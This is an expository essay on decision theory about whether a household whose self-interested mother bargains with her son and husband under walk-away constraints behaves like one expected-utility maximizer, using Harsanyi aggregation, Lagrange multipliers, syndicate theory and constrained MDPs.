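# Whether a composite agent run by a self-interested arbiter reveals a coherent utility function

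## The question and the ideas it rests on

A composite agent is an agent whose parts have aims of their own, such as a household, a firm, a committee or a government. An outside observer sees a single chooser when, for example, a household buys a car or moves to another town. But the members of the household want different things, and somebody has to settle what it will do. When that person decides in their own interest, it is not obvious whether the household's choices will look like those of one rational agent with a fixed set of goals or, if they do, whose goals those are.

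A household can be a composite agent. In this example, its components are a woman's husband and grown son, and each can leave, the husband by divorce and the son by renting a room in town. Each has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes he likes better. The woman is the arbiter. She holds the money, decides for all three, and tries to maximize her own utility.

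Suppose a neighbour records the household's choices for many years and finds one utility function that accounts for all of them. The function might be the mother's, since she does the choosing. It might be a blend of what the components want, since she can do only what will keep them in the house. Or it might be a pattern in the record that matches no one's wishes. The neighbour may also find that no single function fits.

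Becker (1974) argued in *A Theory of Social Interactions* that a family's utility function is identical to that of its head. He attributed this to the head's affection for the others rather than to the head's power. A head who cares enough about the others to give each of them money will undo any shift of income among them. If his wife earns 100 less and he earns 100 more, he gives her 100 more, and both consume what they did before. What the family buys then depends only on its total income, on prices and on the head's tastes.

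The mother in the example has no such affection, so *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (Pollak 2002) fits her case better. Pollak recast Becker's head as the proposer in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish proposer offers the least the other player would accept, while one who cares about her offers more. Even a selfish head cannot impose an arrangement that leaves the others worse off than they would be outside the family. Pollak considers it a matter of definition whether such a head is still a dictator. In ordinary speech he is, since people can flee a dictator's country too. A social choice theorist, for whom a dictator always gets his way, would call him a "quasi-dictator".

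### What the arbiter has to respect

Pollak's limit is a participation constraint, which means that each component must get at least his reservation utility, the utility he would get by refusing or leaving. If a rented room and his own wages would make the son as well off as 20 a week at home, the mother has to give him 20 or lose him. Reservation utility can depend on more than money. Pollak notes that in laboratory ultimatum games, people often reject stingy offers even though they lose money by refusing, and proposers usually offer a substantial share.

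An incentive constraint requires that a component do best by telling the truth or by making the effort the arbiter asks for. Suppose the mother wants to move to a cheaper town an hour from the son's work, and offers to pay him for the inconvenience. If she pays more to a son who minds more, he will claim to mind a great deal. If she asks the husband to run the family shop and cannot watch him, a flat allowance gives him no reason to work hard. In both cases she has to arrange the payments so that the component gains by being honest or working hard, and this usually costs her something.

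Becker thought that in a family with a caring head the second problem would solve itself. If a selfish child does something that costs him *b* and brings his sister a larger amount *c*, the head sees total family income rise and adjusts his gifts until the selfish child also comes out ahead, so the child does it. Becker named this the "rotten kid" theorem, but it holds less widely than he first claimed. Bergstrom's reply, *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed by examples that it fails unless utility is transferable, meaning that one party's utility can pass to another at a one-to-one rate, as with money payments. One example, which Pollak retells, builds on the case of a husband who reads in bed while his wife tries to sleep. In Bergstrom's version, the wife can secretly have the lamp disconnected. The theorem also assumes an arbiter who makes gifts out of concern, whereas a self-interested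 one has to pay for honesty and effort.

### Menus, choices and revealed preference

A menu is the set of options open to the composite on one occasion. A choice function specifies which option the composite picks from each menu, and these choices are all that an outside observer can record. The observer uses them to infer a ranking, called the composite's revealed preference. For example, if a household chooses the coast when it could have chosen the mountains, the observer infers that it ranks the coast higher.

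The inference makes sense only if the recorded choices are consistent. The minimal test is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), under which a household that chooses *a* from a menu that also contains *b* never chooses *b* from another menu that also contains *a*. A household that chooses the coast from {coast, mountains} and the mountains from {coast, mountains, city} violates WARP, since adding the city reversed its ranking of the other two.

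If the record covers every pair and every triple of options and satisfies WARP, one ranking from best to worst reproduces all of the household's choices. This is because WARP rules out cycles when the record includes every triple. For example, the household might pick the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast when offered two at a time. Whichever it then picks from all three, it rejects an option that it chose over that one when offered only the two, which violates WARP.

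Shopping data never cover every pair, so economists who study demand use the strong axiom, which also rules out longer circles. Pollak explains that a household's purchases could have come from one utility-maximizing consumer almost exactly when they satisfy this axiom. Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1956 that for a household of several people this takes highly restrictive assumptions. He worked out the conditions for a whole country and noted that the family case is analogous. Either of two conditions is enough, but the family in the example meets neither. The first is that everyone has identical tastes and splits their spending in the same proportions at every income. The second is that a government redistributes incomes after every change in prices so as to maximize one social utility function.

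### The four axioms

WARP applies to choices of any kind. Many household decisions are risky, though, and their options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences over lotteries. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper on what reward signals can express in machine learning, give them in this form, where A, B and C are any lotteries.

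1. Completeness: the composite ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. Shown the coast and the mountains, the household has a favourite or is equally happy with either.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. A household that puts the coast above the mountains and the mountains above the city puts the coast above the city.
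3. Independence: it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks a gamble between A and C at least as high as the same gamble with B in A's place. Someone who likes apples better than bananas prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For a household that likes the coast best and the city least, there are odds of coast against city that it would swap for a sure week in the mountains.

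Completeness and independence have drawn the most doubt. Completeness allows indifference but rules out having no preference at all, and some versions of the theory do without it. Many early readers thought independence unlikely, and their scepticism extended to the whole theory. Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of agents, explains independence in a way that makes it easier to accept: replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one cannot make the gamble worth less. This is persuasive for one person with one set of tastes, but it is much less clear that a household has to obey it when the swap changes who is content to stay.

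By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the composite's preferences satisfy these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value always ranks lotteries as the composite does. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Continuity provides a way to find the utilities. If the coast is assigned 1 and the city 0, and the household is indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the coast and a 40 per cent chance of the city, then the mountains get 0.6. The starting values are arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to all of them, gives a function that represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different scales for the same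 temperatures.

Choices that satisfy the axioms are coherent, meaning that they all maximize the expected value of one fixed utility function. The converse also holds, so a single clear violation of any axiom shows that no such function exists. But the theorem does not identify whose utility function it is.

### Harsanyi's theorem

For a group, the classic link between the utility of the whole and that of its members comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. There is an exact statement in Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Assume that the group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that every member's ranking does too. Assume also that the group respects unanimity: if every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the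 group, and if in addition one member strictly prefers it, so does the group. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Mongin (1994) writes the result as

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*,

where *u* is the group's utility, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the members', and the *a*'s and *b* are constants. The *a*'s are Pareto weights. Mongin's version uses a thinner unanimity condition, that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The weights could then be negative; the stronger condition makes them positive.

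*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains the reasoning with a table that has one row for each person, one column for each option on the menu, and that person's utility for the option in each cell. Suppose that every member is indifferent between the mountains and a fair coin toss between the coast and the city. By unanimity the household is indifferent too, so its utility for the mountains, like each member's, is halfway between its utilities for the coast and the city. Any relation of this kind among the utilities that holds in every member's row also holds in the household's row, so by elementary linear algebra the household's row is a weighted sum of the members' rows plus a constant.

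The same table shows a weakness in using the theorem as a test. If the members' tastes are diverse enough, their rows share no such dependence, and a weighted sum can then express any expected-utility ranking of that menu. Finding weights that fit one menu therefore proves little unless the same weights also fit other menus.

The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the utility it multiplies. If we double every number in the son's utility function, his weight halves and no one's behavior changes. Greaves chooses each person's scale so that the theorem can be written as a sum without weights. So saying that a weight moves is meaningful only if the scales are fixed.

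Critics have asked whether such a sum counts as utilitarianism, and whether a ranking made for a group should have to satisfy the axioms at all. Greaves sorts the objections at length and defends Harsanyi on the first point, which is a question of ethics and does not affect the algebra. The second objection matters more for a composite agent, because Harsanyi assumed that the group is coherent and did not derive it.

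Two of the theorem's other premises have been studied more closely. One is unanimity, and Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, worked out what follows if it holds only approximately. Suppose the group sometimes passes over an option that all its members favour, but never loses more than a small amount ε of its own utility by doing so. Its utility function then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Small departures from unanimity therefore change the result only slightly, but Nascimento still assumes that the group has an expected-utility function.

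The other premise is that everybody assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, but later theorists often read them as degrees of belief (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If probabilities are degrees of belief, members of a group can disagree about them. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that when they do, fixed weights are no longer the best an agent can do for the people it serves. The weight on each person should instead rise or fall with how well that person's beliefs predict what the agent later observes.

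### Why a self-interested arbiter unsettles the weights

Harsanyi's weights represent how much each member matters to the group, but the mother cares only about herself. She would keep everything if she could, and what the others receive depends on what they could get elsewhere.

For example, suppose we leave the husband out and the household has 100 a week to divide. Each person's utility is the square root of what he or she spends, so extra money matters less the more one has. Leaving is worth as much to the son as 20 a week at home, so the mother gives him 20 and keeps 80. An observer who explains this division as the maximum of a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight 1 on the mother, has to put a weight of one half on the son. Then rents in town fall, and leaving becomes worth 50. The mother now gives him 50, and the fitted weight doubles to 1, although nobody's tastes have changed.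 In this example the fitted weight is also the multiplier on the son's participation constraint, which is the rate at which the mother's best attainable utility falls as the utility he demands rises.

The fitted weight can also change when the value of leaving stays the same. If leaving is still worth 20 but the household has 200 to divide, the mother keeps 180 and the fitted weight is one third.

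The household may still be coherent even though the weights shift. As long as leaving is worth 20 to the son, its choices among sure divisions all fit the mother's own ranking with every division that gives the son less than 20 moved to the bottom, so they satisfy WARP. Lotteries are harder, because a gamble can be acceptable to the son on average even though he would leave if he were given one of its outcomes for certain.

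Incentive constraints can instead lead the household to violate unanimity. In the example of the cheaper town, with everything counted in money, the move is worth 50 to the mother. It costs the son either 10 or 40. Only he knows which, and she considers them equally likely. If she offers him 40, he accepts in either case and she gains 10. If she offers 10, he accepts only when his cost is low, so she gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average. She therefore offers 10 and does not raise it. When the son's cost is 40, the household stays where it is, although moving and paying him 45 would leave both of them better off. She cannot promise to raise the offer after a refusal, because a son with a cost of 10 would then refuse too. The household has settled on an outcome that everyone in it ranks below another one, which violates Harsanyi's premise by more than a negligible amount.

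Economists met these problems in families and firms, and the same problems come up in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that tries to define agents mathematically. Researchers there often model an agent as a coalition of subagents (components) and ask whether such a coalition will turn into an expected-utility maximizer. *Why Subagents?*, a much-discussed essay in the field, models some agents as committees in which every member has a veto. It also notes that a financial market generally has no single utility function, because wealth moves between the traders. Researchers still disagree about whether the members of such a committee would do better to strike a deal and become one maximizer.

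## How constraints become weights on the components

The mother in the example wants to do as well as she can for herself while keeping her son and her husband in the house. Write *u*₀ for her utility, *u*₁ for the son's and *u*₂ for the husband's, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the utility each man would get by leaving. From each menu she picks the option *x* that solves this problem:

maximize *u*₀(*x*) subject to *u*₁(*x*) ≥ *r*₁ and *u*₂(*x*) ≥ *r*₂.

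The arbiter maximizes only her own utility, *u*₀. The men's utilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, must each meet a minimum, but how far an option exceeds it doesn't matter to her. On many menus, she still picks the same option as a planner who cared about all three of them and maximized *u*₀ + λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ for some nonnegative λ₁ and λ₂. These numbers are the multipliers on her two participation constraints and the Pareto weights in the planner's sum.

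### From constraints to a weighted sum

The usual tool is the Lagrangian, which turns each constraint into a term of a sum:

*u*₀(*x*) + λ₁(*u*₁(*x*) − *r*₁) + λ₂(*u*₂(*x*) − *r*₂).

Leaving the son one unit short of *r*₁ lowers this total by λ₁. The reservation utilities add the same constant to every option, so the option with the largest Lagrangian also has the largest *u*₀ + λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂. The remaining step is to find multipliers for which the mother's choice has the largest sum.

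With a single component, a graph is enough. Leave the husband out, and let *V*(*r*) be the most utility the mother can get while the son has at least *r*. *V* can only fall or stay level as *r* rises, because a higher *r* rules out more options. Suppose also that the menu is convex, which means that for any two options and any odds, some option on the menu gives each person at least the average, at those odds, of what the two would give. A menu that contains every lottery over its options is convex. So is the set of ways to divide a sum of money among people to whom extra money matters less the more they have. On a convex menu the graph of *V* bulges upward and has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at *r* and lie on or above it everywhere else. If that line has slope −λ, then for every level *s* of the son's utility

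*V*(*s*) ≤ *V*(*r*) − λ(*s* − *r*).

Now take any option *x* on the menu. The son gets *u*₁(*x*) from it, so the mother gets at most *V*(*u*₁(*x*)). Putting *u*₁(*x*) in place of *s* and moving the λ term to the left gives

*u*₀(*x*) + λ*u*₁(*x*) ≤ *V*(*r*) + λ*r*.

So no option has a weighted sum above *V*(*r*) + λ*r*, and the mother's choice reaches that maximum. If her choice gives the son exactly *r*, she gets *V*(*r*), and the weighted sum is *V*(*r*) + λ*r*. If it gives him more, *V* is level between *r* and what he gets, so the touching line is flat and λ is zero. The weighted sum and the maximum are then both *V*(*r*). With several components, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

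The argument fails if the touching line is vertical. To rule that out, the menu must include an option that gives the son strictly more than *r*, which economists call the Slater condition. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, assume it for contracts that run forever, which keeps their multipliers bounded. Without such an option, a suitable weight may not exist. If a household has exactly 36 a week and the son would leave if he got any less than that, the only acceptable division gives him everything. When mother and son both have square-root utilities, no finite weight on the son reproduces that division, because the planner would always give the mother something.

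There may also be no weight that matches the constraint if the set of options isn't convex. Suppose the household must choose among three towns and cannot toss a coin. The first gives the son 0 and the mother 10, the second gives him 5 and her 4, and the third gives him 10 and her 0. He needs at least 5, so she picks the second town. The weight on the son would have to be at least 1.2 for the second town to match the first, and at most 0.8 for it to match the third, so no weight fits. If they can toss a coin between the first and third towns, and the son accepts 5 on average, the mother prefers the toss because she expects 5 instead of 4. A weight of 1 then fits her choice.

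### The price of a promise

The multiplier is the slope of *V* with its sign reversed, so it is the rate at which the mother gives up her own utility as she promises the son more. Economists who study long-term contracts can track what one party owes another using either the promised utility or the multiplier. The basic method in Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin's (2016) survey of the field, *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, records the utility promised so far. The method that Cole and Kubler extend records the multiplier instead and adds to it whenever a new constraint binds.

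The multiplier λ depends on the scales of the two utilities, as any Pareto weight does, so a value of 0.75 does not mean that the son matters three quarters as much as his mother. Both scales stay fixed in the example that follows.

### Dividing a sum of money

The mother and son with square-root utilities now have a sum *S* to divide. The son will stay only if his utility is at least 6, so he must receive at least 36. The mother would prefer to give him less, so the constraint binds and she gives him exactly 36.

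To find the weight that fits this division, let *x* be the son's share and maximize √(*S* − *x*) + λ√*x*. At the best *x*, moving a little money from one person to the other leaves the sum unchanged, which gives

λ = √*x* / √(*S* − *x*).

When *S* is 100, the mother keeps 64, and λ is 6/8, or 0.75. This is also the rate at which her utility falls as the utility promised to the son rises. If the son demanded 6.1 instead of 6, he would need 37.21, and the mother's utility would fall from 8 to about 7.924. That is a loss of about 0.76 per unit of promised utility, close to λ.

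When *S* is 200, the son still gets 36 and the mother keeps 164, so the multiplier falls to 6/√164, or about 0.47. A planner who kept the weight at 0.75 would give the son 36 per cent of *S*, which here is 72.

| Sum to divide | Son's share under the constraint | Multiplier | Son's share at a fixed weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 1.60 | 18 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 200 | 36 | 0.47 | 72 |
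| 400 | 36 | 0.31 | 144 |

Tastes are the same in every row. The multiplier falls because money matters less to the mother when she has more of it, so a promise that costs her 36 reduces her utility less in a rich household than in a poor one. The fixed-weight planner would give the son only 18 when the sum is 50, which is not enough to keep him, and would overpay him when it is 200 or 400. The mother and the planner divide 100 in the same way, so a neighbour who saw only that division could not tell them apart.

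### When the weights stay fixed

If the mother's favourite option already leaves both men above their reservation utilities, both constraints are slack and both multipliers are zero. She picks what she would pick if the men had no say, so a neighbour who sees only menus of this kind can recover her utility function, up to the usual choice of scale. When the choice is only how to divide money, this happens only if the men would stay even if they received none. It is more common when tastes largely agree, as when the mother's favourite town also suits the son.

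The weights also stay fixed when utility is transferable. Suppose each person's utility is the money value they place on the chosen town, plus or minus any payment. Living on the coast is worth 30 to the mother and 70 to the son, and living in the city is worth 60 to her and 20 to him. Leaving is worth 40 to the son. If they live on the coast, she can charge him 30, which leaves him with 40 and her with 60. If they live in the city, she has to pay him 20, which leaves them with 40 each. She chooses the coast, although the city suits her better, because its total value is larger, 100 compared with 80.

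In general, she must bring each component up to his reservation utility and can keep the rest. Her utility is then the option's total value minus the sum of the reservation utilities. That sum is the same for every option, so she picks the option with the largest total value. If leaving became worth 50 to the son, she would still choose the coast but would have 50 instead of 60. Each extra unit she must promise him lowers her utility by one, so λ is 1 at both values.

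This result holds only if payments can go in either direction. Suppose the son has no money to pay his mother. The coast then gives her 30, and the city gives her 40 after she pays him 20, so she chooses the city. If leaving becomes worth 55 to him, she would have to pay him 35 to live in the city and would keep only 25, so she chooses the coast. Her choice of town now depends on his reservation utility.

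A single constraint on a whole plan also produces a single weight. Suppose the household will have 100 or 200 to divide, with equal probability, and the mother and son agree on a plan before they know which. The son requires an expected utility of 6 from the plan and will keep to it in either case. If the mother gave him 36 in both cases, raising his utility slightly would lower hers by 0.75 per unit in the lean case and 0.47 in the rich one. She can do better by giving him less in the lean case and more in the rich one until the two rates are equal, at about 0.57, which is the weight on his utility in both cases. He then gets 24.7 out of 100 or 49.4 out of 200. His expected utility is still 6, and hers rises from about 10.40 to 10.47.

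Golosov and colleagues give a similar case, where a planner insures many people whose needs change from period to period. The planner has one budget for all periods and, in the simplest version, can see each person's needs. Under efficient insurance, one more unit of consumption has the same need-adjusted value for every person in every period, and that value equals the multiplier on the budget. Each person's consumption therefore depends on their current needs, not on the date or their past needs.

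The mother's plan has a single weight only if the son is willing to stay in the lean case, when his utility is just under 5 and he could have 6 by leaving. If he can leave after learning the sum, she again faces two constraints, each with its own multiplier.

### Groups that share a risk

The mother and son in the last example jointly own a gamble. Economists call a group that takes risky decisions together and divides the proceeds a syndicate, and have asked when a syndicate acts as one expected-utility maximizer. As a practical example, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, describe three oil companies that could buy a drilling lease, and ask whether they need to agree on how to divide costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy.

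The theory begins with Robert Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), which solved a special case in which the group acts like an individual whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of its members. *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) took up the general question. Like the economist Karl Borch, Wilson started from the idea that an efficient way of sharing a gamble maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

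If the weights are fixed and everyone agrees on the probabilities, the group ranks gambles as a single person would. For each possible payoff *S*, it finds the division with the largest weighted sum of its members' utilities, *U*(*S*), and it ranks gambles by the expected value of *U*. This holds whatever the members' tastes. But *U* generally depends on the weights, and a self-interested arbiter's weights change. For the mother, it therefore matters whether the household would rank gambles the same way at every weight.

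Two people with square-root utilities pass this harder test. For a weight of λ on the son, the best division of *S* gives a weighted sum of

√(1 + λ²) × √*S*.

The weight only multiplies √*S* by a constant, so the household ranks gambles by the expected value of √*S* whatever λ is. The even gamble between 100 and 200 is worth as much as a certain payment of about 145.7, however strong the son's claim is. If the son cares about his expected utility over the whole gamble, the mother's best attainable utility also increases with the expected value of √*S*. She therefore chooses among gambles as she would if she lived alone, and then shares the outcome.

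Pratt and Zeckhauser describe exactly which groups are this well behaved. Each member's risk tolerance must be a linear function of wealth, with the same slope for every member, though the intercepts may differ. Risk tolerance measures how much risk a person will bear at a given level of wealth, and it equals −*u*′/*u*″ for a utility function *u*. For a square root utility, it is twice the person's wealth. Groups that meet this condition, called HARA groups (for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion), rank all gambles the same way whatever the weights, and they share every gamble in constant proportions after fixed side payments. The three oil companies could therefore decide on the lease before settling the division.

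A group's attitude to risk can depend on how much its members need in order to stay. Suppose a mother makes the choices for a household and must give her son enough to keep him in it. Her utility is the square root of the money she keeps, while his is the amount he gets, so risk does not bother him. The household can have 45 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. If the son needs an average of 1 to stay, she takes the 45, because keeping 44 gives her a utility of about 6.6, against an average of about 4.9 from the coin. If he needs an average of 44, she takes the coin. The certain 45 would leave her with 1, for a utility of 1, but with the coin she can give him 88 when they win and keep 12, for an average utility of about 1.7. As the son's claim grows, the household behaves more like someone who does not mind risk.

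Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that this kind of reversal is nearly unavoidable for non-HARA groups whose members all dislike risk and agree on the probabilities. From almost any starting position, such a group would turn down two gambles yet accept a lottery between them, which violates the independence axiom. Each gamble may suit a different member, so a lottery over the two can compensate both. The proof covers efficient groups whose members act honestly, and it leaves out hidden effort and private information. It still applies to the mother, because an arbiter who faces only participation constraints would not pass up a change that could benefit everyone, since she would take part of the gain.

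Two people with the same tastes can still fail the test if they disagree about probabilities. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) works through an example in which two people with logarithmic utilities bet on a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the pair are the mother and son, and the number is the fraction of the summer that turns out dry. The mother thinks every value equally likely, so she puts the chance that more than half the summer is dry at 1/2. The son thinks dry summers are more likely and puts it at 3/4. If they have equal weight, he gets more than she does when the summer is dry and less when it is wet, and the pair act as one person with logarithmic utility who puts that chance at 5/8. If the son's weight falls to half the mother's, the household acts on a chance of 7/12. For any given weights, the pair's choices match those of a single person,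 but that person's probabilities change with the weights.

Pratt and Zeckhauser found that when beliefs differ, only groups whose members all have constant risk tolerance avoid the trouble at every weight. The requirement at one given weight is less strict, but Wilson at first overstated it. In his original theorem, a group with differing beliefs acts as one individual if and only if, in every state of the world, each member's share is a straight-line function of the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius showed that such shares are sufficient but not necessary. Their counterexample is a group of three in which the third person has a square-root utility and beliefs equal to the compound beliefs of the first two. The three act as one individual, although the third person's fraction of the payoff grows with the payoff.

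The example works because the pair already act as one person, and that person agrees with the third about the probabilities. The trio cannot be assembled any other way, because the third person and only one of the pair do not form a syndicate. Those two could not be described to the missing member as a single partner with one utility function and one set of beliefs. The published version, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983), concluded that straight-line sharing is necessary only for groups that form smaller syndicates however they are split. A household can look like one agent from outside without containing smaller groups that do.

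### When the right weight fits too many choices

In the cases so far, the weight changed while the rule behind the choice stayed the same. The weight can also stay constant while behaviour changes, because the same weight is consistent with several choices and the constraint permits only some of them.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a small sequential decision problem with two places, left and right, and two reward functions. The decision maker maximizes the first and must keep the second above a threshold, so we can read the first as the arbiter's utility and the second as the component's. From the left, the arbiter can stay, which gives both parties 0, or go right, which gives the arbiter 1 and the component −1. Starting on the right gives both of them 1, and there is no choice to make. Only the first step counts, and the component's expected reward,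 averaged over the possible starting places, must be at least 0.

Suppose they start on the left with probability 0.8. The last column of the table gives the weighted sum when the component's weight is 1.

| Rule when on the left | Arbiter's expected reward | Component's expected reward | Sum at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Go right with probability 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
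| Always go right | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The best rule that satisfies the component is to go right a quarter of the time. The multiplier is 1, since each extra unit promised to the component takes one unit from the arbiter. But no weight singles out this rule. At a weight of 1, all three rules tie, along with every other probability of going right. At any lower weight, a planner would always go right and break the promise. At any higher weight, it would always stay and give up half of what the arbiter could get.

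The correct probability also depends on where the pair are likely to start. If the chance of starting on the left, β, is more than one half, the arbiter should stay with probability (2β − 1)/β. That is 3/4 when β is 0.8 and 1/3 when β is 0.6, although the weight is 1 in both cases. In an ordinary decision problem with one reward function, some fixed rule with no randomizing is best from every starting point. Here, an observer who watched the arbiter only on the left would see its behaviour change with the chance of starting elsewhere.

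Szepesvári compares this to the game of rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She still has to mix her moves evenly, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, the arbiter has to choose the tied rule at which changing the multiplier would make no difference.

Ties of this kind appear wherever the graph of *V* has a straight stretch. In the town example with payments in either direction, the graph is a straight line with slope −1. A weight of 1 determines which town the household lives in but not who pays whom, because the payments cancel in the sum. Cole and Kubler found the same problem in a model where a principal and an agent divide a pie in every period. If the principal can cut the pie at any point, the agent's weight determines his share. If some cuts are impossible and the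 principal randomizes among the rest, two different cuts can tie at the same weight, and a planner who knows only the weight may pick one that breaks the promise to the agent. They solve this by finding the two ends of the straight stretch and drawing a lottery between them, with odds that deliver what the principal owes. In Szepesvári's example, the ends are always staying and always going right, and the odds are three to one.

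The number of constraints limits how much the arbiter needs to randomize. In problems of this type with finitely many states and *n* constraints, some best rule randomizes in at most *n* states. An arbiter with two components to satisfy may need to randomize in two states, but can act predictably in the rest.

Ties also cause trouble for an arbiter that tries to learn the right weight by trial and error. Szepesvári simulated a decision maker that wants to take an action as seldom as possible but has to take it at least half the time. After each round, the weight on this constraint rises if the action was taken too seldom and falls if it was taken more often than required. When the weight adjusted quickly and the behaviour slowly, the decision maker settled on taking the action half the time. When the speeds were reversed, it kept swinging between never and always. He noted that nearly all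 published learning methods with two speeds had them the wrong way round.

From the example, Szepesvári concluded that constraints are a problem for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Adding the rewards together, even with the best possible weights, is not enough to solve a problem with constraints. This does not make the arbiter's behaviour incoherent at any one value of β, since the rule it picks does maximize a weighted sum. But many other rules maximize the same sum, so the sum can't be used to predict which one the arbiter will pick.

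### Why one choice cannot reveal incoherence

The touching-line argument requires only a convex menu and a choice that no other option beats for everyone, however the household made that choice. If the mother and son drew lots among the efficient divisions of 100, every outcome would still fit some weights. The weight on the son would be zero if the mother got everything and would rise with his share. If he got everything, the weight on the mother would have to be zero. A neighbour who has seen only one such choice can always find weights that fit it, so he has learned nothing about whether the household is coherent.

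An observer can learn more from two menus than from one. If he sees the household divide 100 and then 200, the weights of 0.75 and 0.47 rule out a planner with fixed weights on the two square roots. The household's choices could still maximize a single utility function of some other form, such as the mother's own with the divisions that the son would refuse ranked last.

Incoherence requires two choices that contradict each other, and the household in which the son has no money provides a pair. When leaving was worth 40 to him, the mother chose the city and paid him 20, although they could have lived on the coast with no payment. When leaving became worth 55, she chose the coast with no payment, although the city with a payment of 20 was still possible in principle. The neighbour has seen a violation of WARP if he counts every combination of town and payment as part of the menu, but not if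 he counts only the combinations that the son would accept, because at 55 the son would have refused the city with a payment of 20.

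## Walk-away options and the expected-utility axioms

The first case involves only the son, whose reservation utility (the utility he would get by leaving) is the same for every menu. The mother first rules out every option that gives him less than this, and the remaining options are called admissible. She then chooses the admissible option with the highest *u*₀.

Except when there are exact ties, these choices satisfy WARP, as the household's divisions of money did, because adding a third option changes neither what the son will accept nor how the mother ranks the other two. Choices among lotteries also satisfy WARP, as long as the son judges a lottery by his expected utility before the draw and then abides by the result. But the ranking these choices reveal does not respond to probabilities as expected-utility theory requires.

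### Independence and continuity

Suppose the household is looking for a house. Each option is a pair of utilities, the mother's first and the son's second, and the son's reservation utility is 0.5.

- House *p*, near the mother's work, is worth (0.8, 0.5).
- House *q*, which has a workshop for the son, is worth (0.6, 0.9).
- The cramped flat *s*, where they end up if they get neither house, is worth (0.5, 0.2).

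If they can have either house, the mother chooses *p*. It gives the son exactly what he needs to stay, and she prefers it to *q*.

Suppose they have to apply for one house, and each landlord turns away half of all applicants. Applying for *p* is an even gamble between *p* and *s*, worth (0.65, 0.35), and the son would leave rather than accept it. Applying for *q* is worth (0.55, 0.55), which he accepts. So the household applies for *q*, although it would choose *p* if it could have either for certain. This violates independence, because the two gambles differ only in having *p* or *q* as the prize. The son accepts the risk of the flat when applying for *q* because *q* is far enough above his minimum to make up for it, whereas *p* only just meets his minimum.

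In the household, mixing in a bad outcome causes a reversal by making an acceptable option unacceptable. Mixing in a good outcome can also cause one, by making a forbidden option acceptable, as in an example from Bowling and colleagues. Their decision maker maximizes one expected reward and must keep a second expected reward at zero or above. Lottery A averages 0.5 on the first reward and 0 on the second. Outcome B scores 1 and −1, so the constraint forbids it and the decision maker takes A. If A and B are each mixed half and half with an outcome that scores 0 and 1, both mixtures satisfy the constraint. The decision maker then prefers the mixture containing B, which averages 0.5 on the first reward, to the one containing A, which averages 0.25.

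Continuity also fails. The household ranks *p* above *q* and *q* above *s*, so continuity requires some gamble between *p* and *s* to be exactly as good as *q*. But every such gamble ranks below *q*, because even a 1 per cent chance of the flat lowers the son's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.497, and he leaves.

Making *p* a little better for the son only moves the jump to a different probability. If *p* gave him 0.6, gambles with at least a 75 per cent chance of *p* would be admissible and would beat *q*, while gambles with a smaller chance would be inadmissible. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner gave up continuity in 1953 to extend the theory to utilities with several dimensions. Giving up continuity does not help the household, because it also violates independence.

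All the axioms hold inside the admissible region. If two lotteries and their mixtures with a third are all acceptable to the son, the household ranks them by the mother's expected utility, as she would if she lived alone. The violations occur when mixing turns a lottery the son accepts into one he rejects, or the reverse.

### When the mother would rather toss a coin

The mother can do better than applying for *q* by choosing at random which house to apply for, with a probability of one quarter for *p* and three quarters for *q*. The son's expected utility is then exactly 0.5, so he stays, and hers rises from 0.55 to 0.575.

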